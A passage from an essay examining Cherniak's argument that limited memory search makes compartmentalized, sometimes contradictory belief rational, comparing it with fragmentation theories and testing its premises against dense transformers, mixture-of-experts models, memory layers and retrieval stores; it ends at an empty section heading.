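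Contradictions are especially dangerous to a program that reasons by classical logic because, as Copeland explains in *CYC*, every sentence follows from an inconsistent set. For example, "the dam leaks" implies "the dam leaks or the moon is made of cheese". Combined with "the dam does not leak", this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Keeping the two sentences about the dam in separate contexts prevents this inference, so division can limit the damage a contradiction does as well as hide the contradiction. People need this protection less because they would not bother to draw the conclusion about the moon.

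### What is rational about a contradiction

Cherniak sums up the case for compartments in the sentence "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." He thinks an action that looks irrational in isolation can still be one of the acceptable drawbacks of good memory management. This could mean that nobody should blame the agent for its contradictions, that the agent is right to organize its memory in a way that produces them, or that the contradictory beliefs are themselves rational. The argument from memory search supports the claim about organization much better than the other two.

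Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, examines the same tension in decision-making. A traveler decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is a sensible way to save time, but it leads the traveler to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely adequate one for just under $150. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when thinking is not worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", which sounds like a contradiction.

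Herbert Simon avoided the contradiction by counting behavior as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view the traveler's booking is rational because the method was. Thorstad objects that this leaves no way to say that a good method has led to a bad result. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. It can be reasonable not to double-check every quick answer, since checking takes effort and quick answers are often right. But the answer is still a mistake, and people who see why usually withdraw it.

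Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately. A way of deciding how to think can be rational even if the thinking it permits, or the action that follows, is not. Likewise, Smith's way of organizing his memory may be rational, even though it was irrational of him to hold a lit match near a gasoline tank. If someone had reminded him that gasoline burns, he would have seen his mistake and put out the match.

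Agents can have good reasons to limit themselves even when the limits sometimes lead to worse choices. Doyle (1989), in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. This took away options but served him better in the long run. Doyle applies the idea to reasoning programs, whose designers may forbid certain combinations of beliefs and preferences so that the program doesn't have to work out long-term consequences every time. The comparison with memory is imperfect because Ulysses chose his restraint for a particular danger, whereas nobody chooses most of how their own memory is organized. Cherniak also claims only that some division is better than none, which doesn't show that any given contradiction was justified. Smith, for example, could have had a warning sign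 on the tank without changing the rest of his memory.

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, defends the stronger conclusion that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent belief state than to force the whole system into consistency. Some ways of forcing consistency are certainly worse than leaving a contradiction alone. An agent that found a conflict among three beliefs could drop one at random, but it might lose a true belief and keep the false one. It would often do better to wait for more evidence and meanwhile avoid relying on any of the three where the conflict mattered.

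Whether an agent deserves blame is a separate question. Thorstad describes a mother so occupied with food, bills and her children's education that she borrows too much, cannot repay the loan and loses the family's home. She divided her attention sensibly, but Thorstad thinks her family can still blame her for the loan. If so, a sensible way of dividing attention does not always excuse the results. Thorstad's argument depends on this judgment, and other people may feel that someone who did the best she could with limited attention has an excellent excuse.

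Whether a contradiction is excusable also depends on why the agent's beliefs stayed apart. Cherniak mentions psychological studies that linked compartmentalization to people with "authoritarian" personalities, who were thought to use it to protect their self-image. He replies that every large memory needs some compartments. He is right, but this does not excuse a person who avoids comparing two beliefs to spare themselves embarrassment rather than to save search time.

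### When inconsistent beliefs can all be well supported

The claim that contradictory beliefs can themselves be rational depends heavily on how many beliefs are involved. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one of them must be false whatever happens, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. It follows that

average probability of the n beliefs ≤ 1 − 1/n

The average can therefore reach at most 50 percent for two contradictory beliefs, 67 percent for three, and 99.7 percent for 301. So an agent can have excellent evidence for every belief in a large inconsistent set, but not in a small one.

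Compartments can hide small contradictions. Suppose a man reads in an email that a meeting is on Tuesday and hears from a colleague that it is on Wednesday. He files one belief under "email" and the other under "things to tell the team". Each belief is reasonable given the evidence filed with it, but the two pieces of evidence together cannot make both dates probable. His memory may be well organized, and he may have an excuse for missing the conflict, but at least one of his beliefs is poorly supported by his evidence as a whole.

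In the preface paradox, an author who has carefully checked each of the many claims in a book still writes in the preface that it surely contains some mistakes. The author believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false, so these beliefs cannot all be true. Yet the statement about mistakes seems sensible and modest.

Cherniak notices that the plausibility of saying "at least some of my beliefs are false" depends on how many beliefs the statement covers. It would be absurd to say "the dam is sound, and that belief of mine is false", and almost as bad to assert two beliefs and add that at least one of them is false. But the statement is very reasonable when it covers everything a person believes.

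The philosopher Keith Lehrer advised against accepting the statement that some of one's beliefs are false, because accepting it guarantees that one's beliefs are inconsistent. Cherniak thinks this is bad advice based on an idealized picture of memory. A person's belief set is so large and so divided that it is very probably inconsistent already, so accepting the statement does little harm. The statement is also probably true. Making it false would require finding and removing every mistaken belief, which would be a poor use of time and would probably fail.

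This is a good answer for a person's total belief set, but it does not fully explain the paradox. Suppose a reference book makes 300 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true. The claims are consistent, and the author can read all of them in an afternoon. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the statement that at least one is false is about 95 percent likely to be true. Here, adding that statement makes a consistent set inconsistent. A perfect memory would not help, because the author's uncertainty is about the world and does not come from trouble recalling beliefs.

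Lehrer's advice is still unattractive in this case, because the author would have to refuse to believe that at least one claim is false, which is 95 percent likely. Dropping one of the claims would also restore consistency, but each is 99 percent likely and none is more suspect than the others. Keeping every belief guarantees that the author believes at least one falsehood, but the chance of that was already 95 percent. So the preface paradox gives a plausible example of inconsistent beliefs that are rational. But the inconsistency arises from the number of beliefs, so an agent without compartments could be in the same position.

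An author who accepts the statement must give up the rule that any combination of acceptable beliefs is also acceptable. Combining all 300 claims gives the belief that everything in the book is true, which has only a 5 percent chance of being right. Someone who considers the rule essential to reasoning will side with Lehrer.

### In defense of ideal standards

Many philosophers would keep perfect consistency as the standard even though nobody can meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this approach to physics, where introductory models leave out friction and air resistance but still show how force, mass and acceleration are related. Theorists could first work out how an agent without limits should reason, then judge people by how close they come. Rationality seems to come in degrees, which suggests a scale with the ideal agent at the top.

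The encyclopedia raises several doubts about appealing to ideal reasoners. An agent with all information instantly available might not reason at all, so it is unclear what such an agent would be an ideal of. There might also be no best possible agent, only better and better ones, just as there is no fastest possible marathon runner. And physicists who leave out friction later add it back and regard the new model as an improvement, whereas philosophers often treat their description of an ideal reasoner as final.

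The advice to approximate the ideal has a problem when applied to memory. A perfectly rational agent with unlimited resources would not need compartments. A human who became more like that agent only in this respect, losing the compartments but keeping a small active memory, would be Cherniak's agent with no division, which recalls beliefs at random. The number of contradictions is also a poor measure of closeness to the ideal, because a person could reduce it by having hardly any beliefs.

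A common objection to ideal standards is that "ought" implies "can". If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, Beth has no duty to lift it off him, because she can't. Similarly, a person who cannot check all their beliefs for consistency would have no obligation to do so.

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that this principle fails for standards of justified belief, because a person may be unable to form the attitude that best fits their evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Belinda, whose evidence shows that her son is guilty of a crime, but who finds it too disturbing to assess. Many people would say that her evidence still justifies believing he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that a teacher's standard for an "A" may be beyond most students, and that some standards of artistic excellence are beyond normal people. According to the encyclopedia,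 these examples are weaker because somebody can presumably meet those standards.

Belinda's case is convincing about what the evidence supports, but it gives her no guidance on how to spend her time. A finite agent needs to know which beliefs to check and how to organize its memory, and a policy it cannot carry out does not help with either. Cherniak can therefore agree with a defender of ideal standards that a hidden contradiction always includes a false belief, and that two contradictory beliefs can never both be well supported. He can still hold that searching for every contradiction would be irrational.

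The philosopher C. A. Hooker defended Cherniak in 1994 with a more basic objection to the comparison with physics. He distinguished idealizations that merely simplify quantities, which a theorist can reverse, from those that remove essential structure from a theory. Leaving out friction is harmless for a ball rolling down a smooth slope, because the calculation becomes more accurate as the slope gets smoother. But a theory of how brakes work can't leave out friction, because brakes work by friction. Hooker argued that Cherniak's criticism is best understood as the claim that traditional theories of rationality make the second kind of idealization. An agent with unlimited memory and time has no need to decide what to recall or check, so a theory of such an agent doesn't explain how to do these things well.

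Search time behaves like friction, in that a theorist could start with an agent that searches instantly and add search time by degrees. If the agent with 10,000 beliefs could examine them a thousand times faster, it would finish a full search in half a second and have much less need for compartments. Checking consistency with truth tables is different, because even a huge increase in speed lets the agent handle only a few more propositions. For that task, making human beings slightly faster again and again does not lead to the ideal agent, and studying that agent gives little help in deciding which contradictions to look for.

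## How Cherniak's compartments relate to fragmented belief

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis described having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, although any two of them can. He explained this by saying that the beliefs belonged to overlapping fragments, which guided action in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. Fragments sound much like Cherniak's compartments, but the two ideas have separate histories and make different claims.

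### Two routes to divided belief

Cherniak drew on social science and psychology. The 1983 paper quotes Simon's 1947 description of behavior as a mosaic and McGuire's 1960 remark that lasting inconsistency is a sign of "logic-tight" compartments in human thinking. Its notes cite neither Lewis nor Robert Stalnaker, the other main founder of fragmentation theory. Part of the paper goes back to Cherniak's 1977 dissertation at Berkeley, and the journal received the manuscript in November 1980.

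Lewis and Stalnaker started from puzzles about logic, one of which was that people with inconsistent beliefs do not believe everything, although in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry* treats a belief state as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that a person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of them. On this view, anyone who believes p and "if p then q" already believes q and has nothing left to work out. Stalnaker suggested that a person can have several belief states at once, and that deduction sometimes consists in putting them together.

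Later writers connect Cherniak's compartments to fragmented belief. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, credit Lewis and Stalnaker with the idea of fragments and cite Cherniak in a footnote on why access to memory is uneven. Cherniak's 1983 paper assumes a small short-term memory and argues from it to the organization of long-term memory, but Elga and Rayo describe him as arguing that agents need a small short-term memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, find Cherniak's model short on detail and present their own work as extending it.

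The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern turned a similar idea into a formal logic in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). The 1988 journal version does not cite Cherniak but cites Doyle's *A Society of Mind* (1983), which compares proposals for organizing minds into collections of "mental subagents". These citations are not evidence that Cherniak, Lewis and Stalnaker influenced one another.

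### Smith with compartments and with fragments

A compartment is part of a single memory store and is evident in patterns of recall, while a fragment is a whole belief state and is evident in what the person does. Most theorists treat a fragment as coherent, meaning it contains no contradictions and includes whatever follows from its contents. Cherniak makes no such claim about compartments, which can contain contradictions the person has not yet noticed.

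On Cherniak's account, Smith missed the danger of holding a match near gasoline because he searched the wrong part of his memory. But he might have missed it even if the compartment he searched had held all the relevant beliefs, because only a few of its items fit into active memory at once.

On a theory of coherent fragments, one belief state guides Smith when he lights bonfires and another when he needs light. The second cannot contain all three of the beliefs that his match has a flame, that the tank may hold gasoline and that a flame near gasoline can ignite it. If it did, it would also contain the conclusion that he was in danger, and he would put out the match.

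The two accounts make different predictions about harder problems. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes a chess player who overlooks a checkmate two moves away, despite knowing every fact someone would use to explain it. Schwarz objects that fragmentation models do not explain why people can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. Active memory offers an explanation, because a player with room for four items can consider three facts at once but has to combine eight in stages and may lose track. Schwarz also points out that information may be in the wrong format for the task, which neither account explains.

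Reminders are another possible test. If someone says "gasoline burns", both accounts predict that Smith will put out the match. On Cherniak's account, the reminder might bring only that belief to mind. If it instead switches Smith to a different fragment, he should immediately act on the other beliefs in that fragment too, such as that gasoline vapor can spread along the floor to a heater. If he doesn't, that would be weak evidence against fragments in general, because a theorist could say that the reminder had added one belief to the current fragment.

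### The logic of local reasoning

Fagin and Halpern describe an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. In their model, the agent has one or more sets of possible worlds, called frames of mind, and each set contains at least one world. The sets can differ depending on which world is actual. The logic defines two kinds of belief:

- The agent believes p if at least one of its sets has p true in every world.
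- The agent implicitly believes p if p is true in every world that belongs to all of its sets.

Implicit belief is roughly what the agent would believe if it pooled the information in all its frames of mind. If there is only one set, the two definitions agree, and the agent has a single belief state.

The three beliefs about the dam show how the logic works. There are four possible worlds:

| World | It is raining | The dam will break |
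|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | false |
| 3 | false | true |
| 4 | false | false |

Suppose a woman has three frames of mind. When she thinks about the weather, she believes that it is raining, which leaves worlds 1 and 2. When she thinks about engineering, she believes that the dam will break if it rains, which leaves worlds 1, 3 and 4. When she thinks about her house, she believes that the dam will not break, which leaves worlds 2 and 4. Any two of these sets share a world, but no world is in all three. She does not yet believe that the dam will break, because each set includes a world in which it does not.

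Suppose she thinks about the weather and engineering together. Only world 1 is in both sets, so she then believes that the dam will break. When she thinks about her house, she still believes that the dam will not break. She therefore believes p and believes not-p. But she does not believe "p and not-p", because that is false in every world and each of her sets contains at least one world. If she combined all her frames of mind, no world would remain. Every sentence is trivially true throughout an empty set, so she implicitly believes everything, although her actual beliefs are limited.

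This logic fits fragments much better than compartments. If p is true throughout a set and q follows from p, then q is true throughout the set too. The agent therefore never has trouble with a deduction inside one frame of mind, however long the deduction is. If a single frame contained the axioms of number theory, it would also contain all their consequences. The logic does not represent the time needed to search memory, nor does it determine which frame of mind guides the agent at a given moment.

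### Adding an active memory

Research on belief revision studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The standard theory assumes a perfect reasoner with infinite memory, according to *Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (1998). Wassermann's thesis of the same name (2000) instead formalizes a belief state based on the informal work of Cherniak and the philosopher Gilbert Harman.

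The 1998 framework classifies beliefs by whether the agent explicitly represents them, whether they are currently active, and whether the agent accepts them fully or provisionally. Basic operations change a belief's status. In these terms, Smith's belief about gasoline at noon was explicit and fully accepted but inactive. If someone then told him that the tank was empty, he might hold that belief actively but provisionally until he had checked.

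Wassermann also develops a method for focusing on the relevant part of a belief state, and aims to prevent contradictions from making the agent believe everything. The method preserves more of Cherniak's account than the logic of local reasoning does, because it distinguishes what an agent has stored from what it is using. A stored contradiction can then survive because its parts have not been active together, without the agent having two complete views of the world.

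### Information for a purpose

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) begins with examples of information that is easy to access for one task but not for another. Jack can immediately say that his neighbor Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he cannot remember her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. Similarly, an ordinary phone book makes it easy to find a person's number, but finding the owner of a number could mean reading every entry. A reverse phone book, which lists the same entries in numerical order, makes the second task easy.

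Cherniak's definition of compartments does not capture this difference well. It depends on whether a person tends to recall two items together, which is a symmetric relation, while Jack can recall the apartment from the name but not the reverse. Elga and Rayo represent his state of mind with an access table, which lists the information available to him under each condition.

In their theory of decisions, each row of the table pairs a choice condition with a credence function, which assigns probabilities to ways the world might be. The agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to the row for its current condition. Suppose that seeing into the tank is worth 1 to Smith and an explosion would cost him 10,000. The expected value of lighting the match is then 1 − 10,000 × the probability of an explosion. With invented probabilities, two rows of his table might be:

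| Choice condition | Probability of an explosion | Expected value of lighting the match |
|---|---|---|
| Needs light, fire not in mind | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Needs light, fire in mind | 1 in 2 | −4,999 |

According to the rule, Smith should light the match in the first condition. Elga and Rayo treat stopping to think as another option with its own expected value. But Smith has to evaluate that option with the same row, so the low probability that makes lighting the match seem safe may also make thinking about the danger seem pointless.

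The theory is more successful with the problem that many easy steps can lead to a difficult conclusion. Elga and Rayo say that a credence function respects an inference from A to B if it makes B at least as probable as A. Suppose each sentence in a long proof obviously follows from the one before. An agent with a single credence function that respects every step must satisfy

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

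So it must also make the last sentence at least as probable as the first, even if nobody could see the connection without working through the proof. An agent with an access table can instead respect each step in the rows where it is attending to the sentences involved, without already knowing that the first sentence implies the last.

### Fragments as a theory of storage

Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim that people store beliefs in distinct data structures, or fragments, which they can access independently. Elga and Rayo make a weaker claim, since they do not say that the rows of an access table correspond to separate parts of the mind. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, the mind starts to remove a contradiction if p and not-p are in the same fragment, but need not do so if they are in different ones. They also think people usually update one fragment at a time and may have copies of the same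 belief in several.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest how fragments form. Someone who enters a new café opens a fragment for it and stores in it whatever they learn there, including facts unrelated to the café, such as when warblers migrate. They may copy an important fact into another fragment, such as one about warblers. If two fragments with conflicting information become active together, they merge, and the person deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere.

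Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth said that it did not. After a ten-minute distraction, 90 percent of those who saw the correction still referred to these materials in their answers, for example by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. Yet over 90 percent remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both messages and used different fragments for different questions. But participants may have believed only the correction and mentioned paint because they had no better explanation for the fumes.

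Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite a 2008 study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that people draw on different information each time. But averaging can also improve accuracy when both guesses draw on the same information, because random errors in the guesses can cancel out.

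Both findings count against the view Bendaña and Mandelbaum oppose, that people use all their beliefs at once and keep them consistent. The findings are much weaker evidence for separate stores, because a single memory in which different cues bring up different items could produce similar results. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a person who has two databases but can use only one at a time and a person who has one database but can use only half of it. They say they have no idea how to tell poor organization from a poor search procedure. They also suspect that the truth lies between their theory and the view that belief is undivided.

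### Hoek's web of questions

Hoek starts from Cherniak's idea of minimal rationality but rejects the division of belief into fragments. A fragmented agent can believe p in one fragment and not-p in another, so an observer who knows that it believes p cannot infer that it doesn't believe not-p. If the agent switches fragments, a belief that guides it now may not guide it in five minutes. This undermines the predictions that minimal rationality was supposed to make possible. A theorist could require any two fragments to be consistent with each other, but Hoek considers this arbitrary and hard to reconcile with keeping the fragments separate.

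Hoek instead treats beliefs as answers to questions. Some questions are parts of others, so anyone who answers "What date is it?" also answers "What month is it?" A rational agent must not accept an absurdity, and its answer to a large question must match its answers to the parts. So if someone has one belief about Alice's and Bob's ages and another about Bob's and Carmen's, the two beliefs must agree on Bob's age. Chains of overlapping questions connect distant beliefs in a web, without requiring the agent to compare them all.

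Hoek's conditions rule out some contradictions that Cherniak allows. The belief that the dam will break if it rains can answer the two-part question of whether it is raining and whether the dam will break. If someone also believes that it is raining and that the dam will not break, their answer to the two-part question must match both beliefs, so it contradicts the conditional. The conditions therefore exclude this combination, which Cherniak would treat as an ordinary contradiction that takes some reasoning to find.

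Other contradictions can survive. Suppose a host believes that Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a two-sided table, that Bob and Carmen are on opposite sides, and that Alice and Carmen are too. These beliefs cannot all be true. But none of them specifies which side any one person is on, so they agree wherever the questions they answer overlap. The host can miss the contradiction by never asking where all three people are sitting. Smith might similarly have failed to ask the larger question of whether there was a flame near gasoline.

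Hoek's objection is strong against completely isolated fragments but weaker against Cherniak's compartments, which people can search together and whose contents they sometimes compare. On Cherniak's account, an agent can also be predictable without avoiding every direct contradiction, as long as it notices enough of them. Hoek thinks ordinary adults mostly meet the stricter conditions. But if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right about the warehouse fire, most participants violated them within minutes, because the two messages gave opposite answers to the same question.

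### What limited search adds

Cherniak's argument gives an independent reason to expect divided belief. Without one, fragments can look like a device for protecting the possible-worlds theory from counterexamples. An agent with a large memory and little time will find some of its information easier to use in some situations than in others, whether its beliefs are sentences or sets of worlds. This supports access tables especially well, because they describe uneven access without requiring boundaries in memory.

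But the effort of searching memory gives no reason to expect each fragment to be coherent. Lewis and Stalnaker get coherence by representing belief states with possible worlds, none of which contains a contradiction. A theory of storage has to explain how the mind achieves it. A person may easily notice p and not-p in the same fragment, but the separate result about consistency checks suggests that a large fragment could contain subtler contradictions that the person cannot feasibly find.

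The argument does not determine the number of fragments or compartments. For Elga and Rayo, the conditions in an access table should be fine-grained enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description systematic. A table with too many conditions lists what the agent does without explaining it. Different purposes might therefore require different tables for the same person.

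Under Bendaña and Mandelbaum's more definite rule, each new environment opens a new fragment. Someone who had been in 5,000 places would have at least 5,000 fragments. If checking each fragment's heading took 50 milliseconds, finding the right one could take more than four minutes. The mind would need a faster way to match a situation to a heading, perhaps by comparing it with all the headings at once. But if the mind can search headings this way, it might be able to search beliefs this way too, and slow search would no longer explain why it keeps beliefs in separate fragments.

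Copying beliefs into several compartments creates a similar difficulty. If Smith had stored the danger of gasoline with his beliefs about light as well as those about fire, he would have been more likely to think of it. But if an agent with 10,000 beliefs in 100 compartments stored each belief in three compartments, the average compartment would grow from 100 items to 300, and searching it would take 15 seconds instead of 5. The agent would also have to correct three copies whenever it changed its mind. Some copying may still be worthwhile, and the compartments would then overlap, as Lewis's fragments did.

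## Whether the argument holds for networks with fixed compute per token

Cherniak meant the argument to apply to every creature, human or not, with a small active memory and a large, nearly inert store. The 1983 paper warns that staying rational would be a fundamentally different problem for an agent that could search all its beliefs. Large language models are a good test of how far the argument applies because most are transformers, neural networks whose limits are easy to calculate.

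### What is fixed in a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares the token with earlier tokens in the context window and mixes in information from those that match. A feed-forward block then transforms the result without using other tokens. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temporary numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

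A dense network uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. One such network might have 100 billion weights in 100 layers, with about 9,000 numbers in the list for each token. Its weights would require about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, however easy or hard the token is to predict.

The computation needed for attention grows with the number of earlier tokens. Each one adds about 4 × 9,000 operations per layer, half for the comparison and half for the mixing, or 3.6 million over 100 layers. With 1,000 tokens in the context window, attention adds about 2 percent to the operations needed for the weights. With 56,000 tokens it doubles the total, and with a million it takes 18 times as many operations as the weights. Some designs reduce this computation by comparing each token with only part of the context.

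The strong exponential time hypothesis used to give theorists a reason to think that no general method could compute exact attention much faster. That hypothesis and the exponential time hypothesis were both disproved in October 2026, but as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, what they implied may still be true.

The network can also generate more tokens. It takes each new token as input, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning goes through its layers 1,000 times in sequence. Fixed compute per token therefore limits a single forward pass much more than a whole answer.

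### Matching the two memories

Cherniak did not write about transformers, so applying the argument to them takes some interpretation. The weights most naturally correspond to long-term memory, since they store what the network retained from training. The context window and activations together serve as active memory.

A context window is an imperfect match for human active memory, since some windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens and active memory holds about six chunks. A model can also overlook something in its context, because attention divides a fixed amount of influence among all the tokens. A long context is therefore partly a store that the model has to search, and the activations are closer to what a person is thinking about at a given moment.

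A network typically spreads a fact over many weights, each of which helps to store many other facts, so nobody can count its stored items the way Cherniak counted a person's 2.3 million. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the argument about search requires only stored information that can guide what the model writes.

Cherniak's first premise, that stored beliefs guide action only when they are active, takes a different form in these networks. The weights act directly on every token, but a particular fact affects the output only if the activations trigger its retrieval. A common interpretation is that the feed-forward block works as a memory of keys and values. On this view, if the activations don't match a fact's key, the fact contributes almost nothing to the output, even though its weights took part in the calculation. Smith's memory failed in a similar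 way when the need for light did not bring to mind the danger of gasoline.

The second premise, that an agent must recall relevant beliefs often enough, applies easily to these networks. A model that recalled facts at random would write nonsense. Training prevents this by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token more probable, so it plays the role that natural selection and experience play in Cherniak's account. Training also avoids the regress about choosing what to think about, because the network does not have to reason about which facts to recall.

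### Using the whole store for every token

The third premise is that the store is too large to search exhaustively in the time available. This is doubtful for a dense network. Hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could do the arithmetic for one token in 0.2 milliseconds. Fetching the weights, which occupy 100 gigabytes at one byte each, could take 20 milliseconds on hardware that reads five trillion bytes per second.

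A dense network uses all its weights to produce each token, so it processes its whole store in parallel, as in Quine's web of belief. But its activations can carry only a little of what the weights contain, so it lacks the unlimited active memory that Cherniak thought the web required.

Using every weight does not guarantee that a network will find every relevant fact, so it is not an exhaustive search in the full sense. A fact can fail to match the cue, as in Smith's case, or be stored in too early a layer. Suppose someone asks which valley would flood if a certain engineer's dam broke. The network must first retrieve which dam the engineer built, and then which valley lies below it. If it stores the first fact in layer 60 and the second only in layer 30, it identifies the dam too late to look up the valley, and so misses the conclusion despite having used all the relevant weights.

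Storing the fact about the valley a second time, in layer 80, would solve the problem. As with copies in several compartments, the second copy takes up room, and training has to correct both copies if the fact changes.

The number of layers limits how many stored facts a network can combine in sequence. If each lookup depends on the result of the one before, k lookups need at least k layers. A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 such lookups in one forward pass. The limit is probably far lower, since recalling one fact may take several layers, and a fact needed later in the sequence may be stored in an earlier layer. Experiments have found that models can fail at such sequences of lookups.

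A model can get around the limit on compute per token by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written the name of the dam, the next forward pass starts again at layer 1 with the name in its context. Mr. Stitch did something similar when he stored the difference in quality between two suits before comparing their fit. The model is still limited by how long it reasons and whether it writes down the right intermediate results.

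The last three premises are that random search would fail, that the agent therefore needs a heuristic search, and that heuristic search requires grouping related items. A dense network does the same amount of computation for each token however its facts are arranged, so grouping them saves no search time. Any compartments in a dense network must therefore have some other cause.

### Networks that use only some of their weights

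Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer's single feed-forward block is replaced with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or about 5.5 percent. In most layers, it chooses 8 of 256 experts and adds one that processes every token.

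Selecting experts by comparing 256 scores is a heuristic search much like Cherniak's. The scores are like labels in a library, and the network never runs the experts it doesn't select. If a useful fact is stored only in one of those experts, the network cannot use it in that layer for that token.

The resemblance to compartments is weaker. A network that chooses 8 experts out of 256 can combine their contents in about 410 trillion ways, and it makes a new choice for each token at each layer. If the choices were random, the chance that a given expert in one layer would remain unused after 200 tokens would be (1 − 8/256)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

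The experts need not correspond to subjects either. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, because idle experts waste hardware. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious connection between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Cherniak's sixth premise requires related items to be together, but a router can save much computation without grouping them by topic.

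The premise about the size of the store also changes. A mixture of experts could use all its weights for every token if its developers had trained it that way and were willing to pay for roughly 18 times as much computation. They leave most of the weights idle because a large network used in part gives better results for the same money than a small one used in full. This is an economic version of Cherniak's reason, since an exhaustive search is possible but is not the best use of limited resources.

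Memory layers go further. They contain a large table of keys and values, from which the network retrieves only a few entries for each token. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained models with up to 128 billion weights in such layers. Comparing the activations with every key would be expensive, so these layers use a shortcut called product keys. Each full key consists of a first half and a second half, chosen from two separate lists. With 1,000 entries in each list, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 full keys, and the score of a full key is the sum of the scores of its halves:

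score(i, j) = first-half score(i) + second-half score(j)

To find the 32 best keys, the network scores the 2,000 halves, keeps the best 32 from each list, and compares the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. It cannot miss one of the 32 best. If a first half were not among the best 32 in its list, at least 32 other first halves would score higher when combined with the same second half, so no key containing it could be among the best 32 overall. (Ties can be broken either way.)

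Product-key search scores only a tiny fraction of the full keys but is still certain to find the best matches, so it does not fit Cherniak's division between exhaustive searches and heuristic searches that can miss their target. It depends on organization, as Cherniak's fifth premise requires, but that organization is a mathematical structure in the keys and does not have to group related facts together. The search can still miss a relevant fact that does not match the cue.

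DeepSeek's Engram, described in January 2026, adds a table in which the network looks up entries using the last few tokens of the text. Retrieval is very fast because those tokens determine where to look, but the cue is very narrow. The table will not return its entry for "Hoover Dam" when the text refers only to "the dam at Black Canyon", although the rest of the network may still make the connection.

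### Outside stores

Cherniak's premises fit best when a model searches a collection of documents outside itself. In a common arrangement, a separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the model's query, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and copies them into the context window. The originals stay in the collection, as Cherniak's recalled beliefs stay in long-term memory. Until passages are copied, they do not affect the model's output or interact with each other.

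Suppose a store contains 100 million passages, each represented by 1,000 numbers. Comparing a query with all of them takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly as many as applying the weights of a dense 100-billion-weight network to one token. An exhaustive comparison is therefore feasible even at this size, but many systems narrow the search to save time. They might divide the passages into 10,000 groups of 10,000 with similar numbers, compare the query with a typical member of each group, and search the best ten groups. That takes 110,000 comparisons but misses any good match outside those ten groups.

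Reading every passage takes much more computation than comparing every passage with the question. If each passage has 200 tokens, the store contains 20 billion tokens. Processing them all would take the network 4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 46 days at 10¹⁵ operations per second, not counting attention. The model has to read a passage to work out whether it matters in a way that the comparison did not detect. If Smith asked how to see into a dark tank, a passage about an explosion at a garage might be exactly what he needed, but it might not look much like the question. The third premise is therefore false for quick comparison but true for careful reading, which an agent would need to be sure of finding everything relevant.

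The drawback that Cherniak expected also occurs here. If one document lists a meeting for Tuesday and another lists it for Wednesday, the model can notice the conflict only if the search returns both. A query that closely matches one document might miss the other.

The following table applies the six premises to the three arrangements.

| Premise | Dense network | Mixture of experts or memory layers | Outside store |
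|---|---|---|---|
| Only active items guide action | Changes form: all weights act, but a fact needs a matching cue | Changes form in the same way | Holds |
| Recall must be good enough | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The store is too large to search exhaustively | Fails for using every weight | Becomes a question of cost | Fails for comparing, holds for reading |
| Random search would fail | Does not arise | Holds | Holds |
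| The agent needs a heuristic search | Fails | Holds for experts, but product keys find the best matches for certain | Holds for deciding what to read |
| Related items must be grouped | Fails | Weak: the groups need not follow subjects | Often holds, depending on the index |

### Checking consistency on a fixed budget

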